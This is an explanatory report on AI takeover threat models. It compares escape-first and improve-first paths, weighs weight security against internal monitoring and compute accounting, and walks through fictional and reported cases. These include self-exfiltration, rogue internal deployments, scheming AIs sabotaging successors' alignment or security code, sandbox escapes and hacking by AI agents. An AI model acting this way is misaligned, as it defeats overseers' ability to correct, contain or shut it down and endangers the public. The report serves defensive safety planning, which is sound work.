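# Weight security and internal AI control against escape-first and improve-first takeover

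## What escape-first and improve-first mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system gains so much power that people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Published scenarios usually begin with the system on its developer's computers, and it could then take either of two paths. On the escape-first path, the system copies itself out of the company's computers and grows stronger elsewhere. On the improve-first path, it grows stronger inside the company, or shapes a stronger successor there, and breaks out later if it still needs to. Protecting the model against theft helps most obviously against the first path, while monitoring the AI systems that work inside the company and tracking the computing power they use help most obviously against the second. Companies have limited staff and patience for these safeguards, so where they should focus depends partly on which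 path is likelier.

### Weights, accelerators and internal deployment

A trained AI model's weights are a very long list of numbers that hold nearly everything it has learned. Training adjusts these numbers gradually, and afterwards they determine how the model turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines weights as part of a model's parameters. In *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month forecast, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) imagine the weights of a near-future model as a file of several terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary disks. A copy works as well as the original, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. They can also remove most of the developer's safety training by training the model further.

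A computer does billions of multiplications with the weights for every word or piece of a word that a large model produces. Companies run these calculations on accelerators, which are chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that do many of them at once. The number of accelerators limits how many copies of a model can run at the same time and how fast each copy runs, and training a new leading model uses a very large number of them for a long time. People in the field call this computing capacity "compute". An AI whose weights are on a disk outside the company has gained nothing until it finds machines to run on.

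Companies also use their models internally, often before releasing them to the public. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define this internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expected the strongest systems to be used internally first, because automating the work of AI researchers, a company's scarcest and most valuable staff, can put it further ahead of its rivals. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic and OpenAI on the scale of this use. Anthropic reported about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI reported that by November its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

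The Safety Report's glossary defines an AI as misaligned if it tends to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. This includes models that flatter their users but are not expected to attempt a takeover. Both paths require a stronger condition, scheming, which Stix and colleagues define as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. Whether future systems will scheme is a separate dispute, and the comparison of the paths assumes that one does.

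Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of a developer's systems, by people or by an AI. In self-exfiltration, an AI copies out its own weights. Weight security is the set of measures that prevent anyone from copying out or altering the weights without permission. One such measure is an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a machine or network in a given time. RAND, an American research institute, grades weight security from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker the defences should stop. *AI 2027* summarises SL3 as protection against insiders and the most capable criminal groups, and SL4 and SL5 as protection against nation states.

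Internal control measures are the monitoring, permissions and review that limit what a possibly misaligned AI can do inside the company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "control" similarly, to mean monitoring a system after it is created and intervening where needed. Alignment means building or modifying the system so that it has the intended behaviour, goals and values. Monitoring coverage is the share of AI activity that a human or machine monitor examines. Compute accounting means matching all the accelerator time that a developer owns or rents against declared uses, so that undeclared use shows up as a gap.

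AI R&D acceleration is how much faster AI development goes because AI does part of the work. *AI 2027* expresses it as a multiplier. At 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier excludes growth in compute, which accounts for about half of AI progress in the forecast, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

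### The two chains of steps

The escape-first path has four steps:

1. The AI's weights leave the developer's control.
2. A copy finds hardware outside and survives there.
3. The copy gains capability or resources, such as money, compute or human helpers.
4. It takes power.

The improve-first path has three:

1. An AI at work inside the developer steers the development of new models, or uses compute without anyone noticing.
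2. A much more capable AI results, either an improved version of the same system or a successor that it has shaped.
3. That AI breaks out, or stays where it is and rules from inside.

Escape-first and improve-first takeovers differ in where the AI is when it becomes much more capable. An AI that improves slightly inside, escapes, and makes its large gains outside is still on the escape-first path. "Much more capable" has no sharp threshold, so some scenarios will be borderline.

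A takeover along either chain needs every step to succeed, so a defender has to block only one step. An escape-first AI has to get out with the abilities it already has and then make do with whatever hardware it can reach. An improve-first AI works on the developer's own accelerators, which may be the best in the world, but it has to stay trusted or unnoticed for as long as the improvement takes.

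### Rogue deployments

Buck Shlegeris introduced a useful way to sort these cases in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, published in 2024 by Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. A rogue deployment is a deployment of a model without the developer's safety measures. Shlegeris gives three examples, which occur at different points on the two chains.

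An AI might hack its own data centre and run itself there while hiding this from its creators. This is an internal rogue deployment, and it is one way to begin the improve-first chain, although the AI could also use it as a base for copying its weights out. An AI might instead exfiltrate itself and run on servers that nobody monitors. This is an external rogue deployment, and it completes the first two steps of the escape-first chain. A person might also steal the model and run it in their own data centre. That deployment is external too, but the thief controls the model, which gets further along the chain only if the thief also loses control of it. People can start internal rogue deployments as well. Shlegeris mentions employees who skip the safety steps, and outside hackers who cannot get the weights out and so run the model where it is.

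He reserves the word "catastrophe" for the end result, such as an AI amassing power, and does not count the escape itself. A catastrophe with a rogue deployment has two stages. First, something goes wrong while the safety measures are in place, and an unguarded copy starts to run. Then that copy does the damage. In a catastrophe without a rogue deployment, the safety measures were running the whole time but were not enough to prevent it.

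The distinction matters because of a difference in difficulty. Gaining power on a global scale, through wealth, weapons or mass influence, is extremely hard for people. An AI not wildly cleverer than people would need many actions to do it, which would give monitors many chances to catch one. Starting an unguarded copy might take very few actions, and the rest of the work would then go unmonitored. This argument depends on the AI not being wildly cleverer than people, which Shlegeris assumes only for the early generations of powerful models. He also names an exception. The best case he has heard for a catastrophe in few actions and with no rogue deployment is an AI that sabotages the alignment of its successors. Such an AI would be following the improve-first path entirely through work it was assigned.

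Internal rogue deployment differs from improve-first. A rogue deployment can use anything from a handful of accelerators for an hour to most of a data centre, and a handful of accelerators will not train a much stronger model. An AI on the improve-first path has to obtain far more compute in secret or steer the research that the company is already paying for. In Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, Ryan Greenblatt places large undeclared training runs in the same category of violations as rogue deployments, and ranks internal rogue deployments above self-exfiltration as a threat.

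### The orders in published scenarios

The best-known recent escape-first story is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to SuperSummary's study guide of the same name, a company called Galvanic has its new model, Sable, work on mathematical problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs. During the run, Sable finds that it could get more of what it wants by escaping, and it shapes its reasoning so that the next round of training will strengthen the habits it prefers (AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the passage from page 128). Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. Sable then steals its own eight-terabyte weight file and gains access to 2,000 GPUs, one percent of the number it used during the sixteen-hour run.

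Sable tries to improve itself but stops, because further training would change its goals and it cannot yet redesign itself by hand. It goes back into Galvanic's systems and replaces the weights of a smaller model, Sable-mini, with weights of its own choosing (page 136 of the book), a failure of weight security in which weights are put in rather than taken out. Sable gathers money, helpers and influence, and sets off a pandemic that leaves people dependent on AI. It already has most of its power when, three years after its creation, it understands its own workings well enough to rewrite itself and become superintelligent (far more capable than any human).

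This is an escape-first story with a small improve-first element, since Sable steers its own training before it leaves. The authors offer only the ending as a prediction, not the order of events. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, on the book's website, they write that they could have described a more careful company and a much smarter AI that escapes much later. They thought that version would be less realistic, given how companies behave, and harder to write. They kept Sable relatively unintelligent for as long as they could.

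*AI 2027* has two endings, and its race ending is improve-first almost throughout. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its research with a series of models. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. Agent-4 is misaligned and schemes against the company, but it does not try to leave its data centre, because OpenBrain will let it design the next model if it keeps looking trustworthy. Internal monitoring detects a problem when an older model, Agent-3, finds evidence of sabotage. The safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using it.

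Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 gains autonomy by being extraordinarily useful. It could perhaps attempt an open coup in December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down, so it waits. By mid-2028 it has almost complete control of OpenBrain's compute, and people have put it to work throughout government and the economy. It never needs to steal its own weights, because people install it wherever it wants to go. It makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and their joint successor kills nearly everyone in 2030.

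In the story, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights from OpenBrain in February 2027. The theft doesn't free any AI, but it helps a Chinese company keep up, and fear of that company is the main argument for keeping Agent-4 running. Poor weight security can therefore contribute indirectly to an improve-first takeover. The officials, however, worry mainly about an AI that escapes and allies itself with a foreign power.

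In both stories, an AI that wants a stronger successor has to make sure that the successor shares its goals. Sable, which has escaped and is short of hardware, takes three years to solve this problem. Agent-4, which stays inside OpenBrain and has hundreds of thousands of copies and the company's data centres to work with, solves it within a couple of months. The two fictional AIs also differ in ability, so the contrast proves little about compute alone, but it shows what each story presents as the benefit of staying. *AI 2027* aimed for predictive accuracy and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. It also warns that its timeline is much less grounded after 2026, and that the events of 2027 could unfold up to five times slower or faster.

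The improve-first order is the older of the two among the sources here. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in the reading group notes *Superintelligence 8*, sets out four phases. First, researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. The AI then takes over that work and causes an intelligence explosion. Next it prepares covertly, and finally it acts in the open. It escapes during the covert phase, and only "if need be". The notes also record an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. If he is right, the last step is weaker on both paths, but more so on the improve-first path, which depends nearly entirely on the gain in intelligence.

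Some cases fit neither chain. A model whose weights are publicly available for download has nothing to escape from. Shlegeris describes a widely used model that slowly shifts public opinion with every safety measure running, which requires neither an escape nor a stronger successor. Agents can also do harm outside the developer's systems without moving their weights, because they need only a network connection. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, several of Anthropic's Claude models got onto the internet from supposedly sealed-off environments as early as April 2026 and hacked into three organisations.

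## Why the order would decide which safeguard matters most

The argument for letting the likelier path decide which safeguard comes first has four premises:

1. Each path has a step that the AI cannot skip.
2. A safeguard is decisive for a path if it blocks that step and little else does.
3. The safeguards that block the step differ between the two paths.
4. The safeguard has to be in place before the AI takes the step.

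Each premise needs qualifying, and the qualifications do not all favour the same safeguard.

### Steps that cannot be skipped

These steps are the weights leaving the company on the escape-first path and the AI becoming more capable inside the company on the improve-first path.

However, an AI can act outside while its weights stay inside, as Anthropic's models did. In *But have the weights left the server*, a 2026 forum discussion held after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, several contributors pointed out that companies usually keep the weights on different machines from the ones where an agent runs its code, so an agent can leave its test environment without reaching the weights. Another replied that the location of the weights may not be decisive, because an agent that can still reach the model from outside already has a foothold there.

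The two paths also leave out some of the ways an AI could cause harm. A 2025 report by Anthropic lists nine ways in which sabotage by an AI could lead to a later catastrophe. One of them, self-exfiltration, belongs to the escape-first path. A lasting rogue deployment inside the company, hidden flaws in code that help later misaligned models, and tampering with those models' training data could all begin an improve-first takeover. Leaks that damage the developer and sabotage of research at other large AI developers fit neither path.

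The premise still holds because it is conditional. In an escape-first takeover the weights leave by definition, whatever else an AI might do instead. An agent that works outside while its weights stay inside also still depends on the developer's machines for every step, and the developer can cut it off after noticing. But the argument then applies only to dividing effort between two paths, and a company that set its whole safety budget this way would neglect several of Anthropic's nine paths.

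### Other safeguards on the same step

Weight security is seldom the only obstacle to an escape-first takeover by a scheming AI. An AI that tries to steal its own weights is still inside the company while it tries, so the monitors that watch internal agents may also catch it. If it escapes anyway, it still has to find hardware to run on.

Fewer safeguards stand in the way of an improve-first takeover. A cap on outgoing data doesn't hinder an AI that isn't trying to leave, and the AI doesn't need to find its own hardware because the company supplies it. Its success depends mostly on whether people or monitoring systems detect what it does to the next model or that compute is missing. When the attacker is an AI, internal control measures therefore come closer to deciding the outcome of an improve-first attempt than weight security does for an escape-first attempt.

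Weight security is nearly the whole defence against human thieves, because monitoring AI agents does little to stop an employee who copies the weights for a foreign government. *What's the short timeline plan?* names secure weights as one of two minimum requirements for companies if AI can soon replace top researchers, and asks for SL4 or higher by the time it can. Once someone else has the weights, nobody can guarantee that the new holder will apply the developer's alignment work, so most of that work loses much of its effect. This is a reason to treat weight security as a precondition for other safety work, even if escape is not the most dangerous thing a misaligned AI could do.

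### How far the safeguards overlap

Nobody would need to know the order if the same measures blocked both paths, and the measures do overlap to some extent. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares employees who secretly work against the company with AIs that scheme. Both are insiders who misuse access the company gave them. Either might take the weights out of the company, use the model internally for forbidden purposes, or plant hidden loyalties in a successor. Security specialists know much more about human insiders than about scheming AIs, and many measures against spies can be extended to AIs.

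In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) advise government agencies and contractors to treat the AI models they deploy as possible insider threats. Their memorandum, published by Apollo Research, counts both sabotage and self-exfiltration as insider threats. In an earlier essay on rogue deployments for Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris went further and suggested that guarding against rogue employees and outside attackers might mostly suffice against scheming AIs too. If so, a company that couldn't be persuaded to worry about schemers might still be safe from those of roughly human ability.

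The comparison of spies and schemers published by Shlegeris's own organisation is less hopeful. It concludes that defences against spies will not be enough against scheming AIs. A colleague who checks a spy's work is probably honest, since even one spy in ten employees would be extraordinary. But if one copy of a model schemes, other copies may well do so too, so a company learns little by having them check one another. AIs also take many more actions than employees, which makes a few harmful ones harder to find, and they may have abilities that nobody has measured. Some differences help the defender. A company can control what information an AI receives, whereas its employees can talk to anyone outside work. Catching an AI once also lets the company run experiments on the same model, whereas catching one spy may leave the others in place.

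Most of these differences concern monitoring and review, and barely affect the physical and network barriers around the weights. The clearest overlap between the two paths is access to the weights. Shlegeris thought that internal rogue deployments would probably be a big problem if AIs did much of their research with direct access to weights. An AI also needs some access to copy the weights out. Keeping most agents away from the weights therefore hinders both paths, but it also hinders some of the research the agents are there to do.

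The more specialised measures overlap much less. An egress limit cannot reveal an undeclared training run, and even a complete record of accelerator use will not reveal a spy carrying out a disk. The order therefore matters when a company decides which specialised measures should get its money and staff. It should want general measures, such as tight permissions, on either path.

Weight security also helps protect against theft by foreign governments, so it is useful even if no AI ever schemes. Redwood Research roughly estimated the chance that foreign governments will try to steal the technology at about 80 percent, and the plausibility of AIs that pretend to be aligned at about 25 percent. However, it rated such AIs as the more worrying of the two threats if both appear.

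### Correcting a mistake afterwards

The demand that safeguards be ready in advance is easiest to defend for escape. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration* quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike, whose rule of thumb for the near future is that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's servers. Once it runs elsewhere, the owners of those machines may not respond or cooperate. An escape is probably impossible to reverse, because copies and backups are easy to make and very hard to find in full.

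While the AI is still inside the company, the developer has more room to correct problems late. As Shlegeris notes in the Redwood Research essay, the developer knows where its data centre is and can shut it down, which is expensive but reliable. Some kinds of sabotage also take effect slowly. A reader of Ryan Greenblatt's essay on threat priorities, also for Redwood Research, gave the example of training data that would make the next generation of models misaligned. Such data could do enormous harm, but the company has time to find it before training begins. OpenAI has also paused an internal deployment while it built new safeguards, a decision the blogger thezvi praised in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*.

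Late correction works only if someone notices the problem and the company then acts. In *AI 2027*, the safety team noticed, but the committee voted to carry on. thezvi doubted that monitoring could remain a solution for long if models keep trying to get round restrictions and become better at it. As AIs take over more of the research, staff will also understand less of what happens on their own machines. Internal control therefore has a deadline too, though a later and less definite one, sometime before the stronger AI can prevent its own shutdown.

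A company might rightly judge that internal control will prevent more harm overall and still finish its weight security first, because it gets no second attempt after an escape. A reply in *Dan Braun's Shortform* argues that weight security helps even if it only delays an escape. Developers can use the extra time to put large amounts of AI labour into finding cheaper and more robust ways to align models, or to build the case for stronger coordination.

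### Greenblatt's case for putting internal deployments first

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt lists rogue internal deployments as the first threat and self-exfiltration, together with other security failures, as the third. The second item is the task of getting useful work out of possibly misaligned AIs without sabotage, above all safety research that people can check easily.

An internal deployment can have compute and privileged access that an escaped copy lacks. Greenblatt's worst case is an AI that uses a large share of the company's compute, say 25 percent, without anyone noticing, and can tamper with any code that runs in the data centre. Such an AI would in effect control the company's core operations. It could use the compute to develop biological weapons or better cyberattacks, to plan, or to do its own AI research. It could use its access to sabotage the company's alignment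 research and interfere with the alignment techniques used on new models. Greenblatt considers an undetected deployment of this severity nearly as bad as any problem could be.

An escaped copy would by default have much less compute. Other developers with similarly capable models would outpace it, and it could no longer interfere with work inside the company. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration* quotes Leike reaching much the same conclusion. He argues that an escaped model would need many GPUs and world-class machine learning skill to stay at the frontier. If it could improve itself under those conditions, its original owner could do the same with the model, given good enough alignment techniques. He thinks the model's abilities would more likely become outdated and it would settle for earning enough to pay for its compute, perhaps through crime, which could do a lot of damage without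 being a catastrophe.

Three of the exceptions to this ranking make escape more dangerous than it otherwise looks. The first is that if developers pause for several years to work on safety, an escaped copy won't stop with them, so the pause may no longer be viable. A contributor to *But have the weights left the server* similarly argued that rogue AIs could not improve faster than those in the companies, but might still lead to a takeover by making a pause impossible.

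Escape is also worse where attack is much easier than defence. If a small group with the right knowledge can do immense harm and the world spends too little on protection, a sufficiently capable AI could be lethal without a large data centre. An escaped AI could also get the compute it lacks by allying with a government that has plenty of hardware but was unable to steal the model. Greenblatt mentions this possibility only briefly, but it undermines his main reason for ranking escape lower, which is the AI's shortage of compute.

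Greenblatt's remaining exception, by contrast, is that one more copy at large adds less danger if the weights are already public or many groups have stolen them. He would still rather have people control the copies than a rogue AI. But if other rogue AIs have already taken the best opportunities to make money, a newly escaped AI won't be able to pay for many copies of itself.

The order also depends on how much delay a developer will accept. Greenblatt's main list assumes a company willing to pause for about six months to reduce the risk of misalignment.

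| Willingness to pause | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Useful, unsabotaged work | Rogue internal deployments | Self-exfiltration |
| About six months | Rogue internal deployments | Useful, unsabotaged work | Self-exfiltration |
| More than five years | Rogue internal deployments | Self-exfiltration (possibly) | Useful, unsabotaged work |

If there is little willingness to pause, useful work becomes the top priority because stopping internal deployments may be infeasible. An escape also does less harm in this case, since there would be no pause for it to disrupt. Preventing self-exfiltration becomes a higher priority when there is great willingness to pause, because an escaped copy would then seriously threaten a long pause.

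Greenblatt (2025) describes a similar range of political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation to gain about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months. Plan D has only a small team inside the company and limited compute. Together with the table, this range suggests that governments hoping for Plan A should care much more about escape than a hurried company in Plan C should.

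Greenblatt is more sure that severe internal deployments would be terrible than that they can happen. A company ought to notice if a quarter of its accelerators are running something else. He finds such a deployment most plausible once AIs do most AI research on their own, because people would then know much less about what runs in the data centre, and fast, well-coordinated AIs might outpace human checks. Even so, he calls the feasibility quite unclear and asks security experts to study it. The ranking is therefore based mostly on severity, and someone who thinks ordinary bookkeeping would expose the missing compute could reasonably reverse it.

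By 2026 he had shifted the emphasis. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommended course of events from the group behind *AI 2027*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises an accompanying plan by Greenblatt and a co-author for less fortunate circumstances, in which a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months. Their disclaimer calls the plan a very rough draft. It lists these threats, from most to least important:

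1. AIs build hidden loyalties or flaws into future models.
2. AIs sabotage safety work, or hold back their best efforts.
3. AIs gain political influence, for instance over the company itself.
4. AIs escape, or pass the company's research secrets to others.

Miscellaneous lesser threats come next. Rogue internal deployments are no longer ranked separately, because the plan treats them as a means to all the other threats and treats preventing them as a key intermediate goal.

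The argument is that whoever shapes the AIs in the giant data centres will probably shape everything after them. A misaligned AI already works in one of those data centres, so its obvious course is to make sure the next models share its goals. To gain as much by escaping, it would have to win over another AI project, illegally obtain a huge amount of compute, or cause a catastrophe with very little compute. The plan still puts protecting weights first in its brief treatment of security. This is consistent with the argument because a company whose safety plan is to use up a few months' lead can lose that lead to a human thief, whatever its AIs intend.

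The plan also suggests that the order an AI would choose may depend on how well its copies work together. If copies of a model share goals or coordinate well, waiting inside looks attractive because each copy can trust the others and the successor to carry on. If their goals conflict, a copy that waits may gain nothing, and desperate attempts with a good chance of discovery, possibly including an early escape, become more likely. On this view, companies should expect badly coordinated AIs to try sooner and get caught more often, and should worry most about internal control once copies act together.

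### An invented example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these judgements lead to a decision. Each number is the chance that a step succeeds if all the earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying the numbers in a row gives the risk of a takeover on that path.

| Path | First factor | Second factor | Third factor | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape-first | Weights leave: 0.10 | Copy survives: 0.5 | Copy grows strong enough: 0.1 | 0.005 |
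| Improve-first | AI steers development undetected: 0.05 | Much stronger AI results: 0.4 | Breakout succeeds: 0.5 | 0.010 |

Suppose the company can fund only one project. Better weight security would halve the chance that the weights leave the company, from 0.10 to 0.05, and lower the chance of takeover by 0.0025. Better internal control would halve the chance of undetected steering, from 0.05 to 0.025, and lower the chance of takeover by 0.005. Internal control is the better choice in this example, even though escape is twice as likely as undetected steering, because an escaped copy rarely grows strong enough to take over.

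The low third factor for escape reflects Greenblatt's and Leike's doubts about outside compute, and the result depends on it. If that factor is *x*, better weight security reduces the risk by 0.05 × 0.5 × *x*, or 0.025*x*. This exceeds 0.005 when *x* is above 0.2, which could plausibly happen if the AI allied with a well-equipped state or if attack were far easier than defence.

The comparison assumes that both projects cost the same, but Shlegeris was optimistic about simple measures against weight theft and unsure what it would cost to monitor all internal use carefully enough. With the original numbers, weight security is the better investment if it costs less than half as much as internal control. A company could therefore agree with Greenblatt about which threat is worst and still work on weight security first.

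However, Leike points out that only more capable models will get through tighter security. If better weight security halves the first escape factor but raises the third from 0.1 to 0.15, the remaining risk is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.00375, so security reduces the risk by 0.00125 instead of 0.0025.

The calculation so far assumes that weight security has no effect on the improve-first path. But an AI that grows strong inside and then wants to leave has to get past the same barriers. Suppose that weight security also lowers the chance of a successful breakout from 0.5 to 0.45. The improve-first risk becomes 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.009, a further reduction of 0.001. If we set Leike's complication aside, weight security now reduces the total risk by 0.0035. That is still less than the reduction from internal control, but the tipping point for *x* drops from 0.2 to 0.16. Weight security would have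 to lower the chance of a successful breakout to 0.375 for the two projects to tie at the original *x* of 0.1.

It probably couldn't do even a fraction of that against a much stronger AI. RAND's scale only goes up to nation states, and the AI at the end of the improve-first path may be far more capable than any state. Greenblatt expects rogue internal deployments to become more clearly possible once AIs are wildly superhuman, unless the defences are superhuman too. The same presumably applies to breaching the barriers around the weights. By then, AIs may also have built much of the company's security. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt warns that sabotage of security work makes later failures more likely. An AI that has steered development unnoticed for months may therefore face barriers that it helped to weaken.

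Some barriers might hold longer than others. An AI can't overcome a physical limit on outgoing data through cleverness alone, but it may be able to persuade the people who can raise the limit. It also matters whether the AI wants to leave at all. The barriers would achieve nothing against an AI in the position of Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, which had no need to steal its weights. If the barriers lower the breakout factor only from 0.5 to 0.49, the extra reduction in risk is 0.0002 instead of 0.001, and the case for weight security has to rest almost entirely on the escape-first path.

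## Weight security levels and detection of stolen weights

The usual scale for weight security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which estimated what it would take to stop different kinds of thieves from copying a leading AI model. The researchers interviewed 32 people, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to obtain weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They focused on weights partly because weights are easier to protect than a company's other secrets. A file of a terabyte or more is hard to move unnoticed, whereas an engineer can remember how a model is designed.

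### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources and skill they put into a single operation. Each class can do everything the classes below it can. A system reaches a security level if it can probably stop attackers in the class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, access for relevant staff only, a log of who used them |
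| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, hardware security keys, outside experts who try to break in |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central copies behind software that makes copying hard, two people to approve changes to sensitive code, background checks |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers, which can each run over 100 a year | Physically separate machines for the weights, hardware limits on everything they send out, a security team of about 100 |
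| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network or special tamper-proof devices, armed guards, nobody working alone |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. From SL3 upwards, RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 needs two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

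The levels are expert judgements, and the experts agreed much more about the lower ones. Some thought the measures for SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The classes may also shift as AI improves. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. In July 2026, for example, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express.

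### Where a misaligned AI fits

RAND classifies attackers by a combination of funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access to the organisation. A misaligned AI would rank high on some of these and very low on others.

An AI that tries to take its own weights starts inside the company, which places it in at least the third class of attacker, alongside disgruntled employees. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company at SL2 may therefore be reasonably safe from ordinary criminals but have almost nothing designed to stop its own AI from taking the weights.

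The AI may also have a very large workforce. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a fifth-class operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Anthropic's 30,000 simultaneous agents outnumber them thirty to one. The agents have assigned work, and monitors watch at least some of it, so they are not equivalent to 30,000 hackers. But their numbers matter for any rule that sets an allowance per person. As one option for SL3, RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take 1 GB of output a month from a secure machine, with perhaps 50 accounts in all, for a total of 50 GB a month. If a company gave 30,000 agents the same allowance, the total would be 30 TB a month. A company that gives agents their own accounts therefore needs a limit on the total.

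On the other hand, an AI inside a data centre can't physically enter a room, and it starts without money for bribes or government support. It might persuade an employee to help, but that takes time and risks discovery. An AI could therefore be as good as a state at finding software flaws but no better than an amateur at getting past a guard. RAND's scale doesn't fit such an attacker, because each class includes all the abilities of the classes below. Asking which individual measures still work against an AI would be more useful than assigning it a class on the scale.

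Security measures that depend on software are hard to trust if the AI writes the software. SL3 requires at least two people to approve a change to sensitive code, and SL4 adds a wait of at least a day so that others can see and block the change. Both rules are much less useful if copies of the same model write and review the change.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found a related gap in what AI companies publish. Using public documents and some of their own assumptions, they modelled a generic developer that uses AI agents to write code. Its safeguards include automatic tests that flag code edits affecting bandwidth or access to files. The documents describe these tests but do not identify who decides what they should enforce. Reviewers also judge one change at a time, so a series of harmless-looking changes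 could gradually weaken the protection without anyone assessing their combined effect. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have put someone in charge of this without disclosing it.

At SL4 and above, RAND requires hardware, not just software, to enforce the rules at the most critical points. RAND chose this with foreign intelligence services in mind, but it works even better against a misaligned AI. An agent with permission to edit code can change a software limit on data transfer, but if the limit is a cable's capacity, someone has to replace the cable.

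Measures against human insiders need more adaptation. RAND bases its insider programmes at SL3 and SL4 largely on guidance that the US government wrote for its own staff and contractors. Pistillo and colleagues point out that most such policies define an insider as a person or personnel, so they may not cover an AI with the same access. The researchers recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and having a procedure for withdrawing their access. Their advice is for government agencies, but an AI company that copied the government's insider rules unchanged would have the same gap.

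### Preparing for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore mainly covers things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

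A primary use case for SL5 is a company close to automating its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that a model would by then be worth more for its work inside the company than for serving customers, which makes disconnecting it from the internet more practical. An improve-first takeover also becomes most plausible during this period. Work on SL5 and on internal control would probably compete for many of the same engineers.

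The design has an outer and an inner zone. The outer zone is a network with no connection to any outside network, although it can link several of the company's sites through encrypted lines. It contains "Weight Enclaves", each within a single building, where the company trains and runs its most sensitive models and only tested and signed code may run. AI agents run their research experiments in confined environments in the outer zone, and this separation from the weights hinders both escape-first and improve-first takeover.

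The design also lets data leave an enclave only slowly, so anything large has to travel to another site on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Today's AI chips lack some of the protection the design needs, and manufacturers would take years to add it.

The draft classes misaligned AI as a distinct form of insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues think that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against such an AI, but this version has no measures specific to AI and leaves them to later versions. The omission could cause problems because the building rules a company follows depend on whether it is worried only about stolen weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, stolen research ideas and what the draft calls "autonomy threats". A company that plans only for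 theft could end up with a facility poorly suited to containing an AI, and it would have to choose its rules years before it knew whether its models scheme.

Even securing weights to SL5 leaves much of what a rival wants to know unprotected. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's levels to the techniques that make AI development more efficient. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Techniques are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. A conversation may be enough to leak one, and limiting outgoing data does not prevent that. However, a thief with only the techniques still needs the hardware to train a model, while a thief with the weights can use the model straight away.

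### Egress limits in numbers

An egress limit works because a weight file is much larger than most of what a company needs to send out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. Sending out the whole file takes at least as long as its size divided by the permitted rate.

| Outgoing rate | Time for 1 TB to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 17 minutes |
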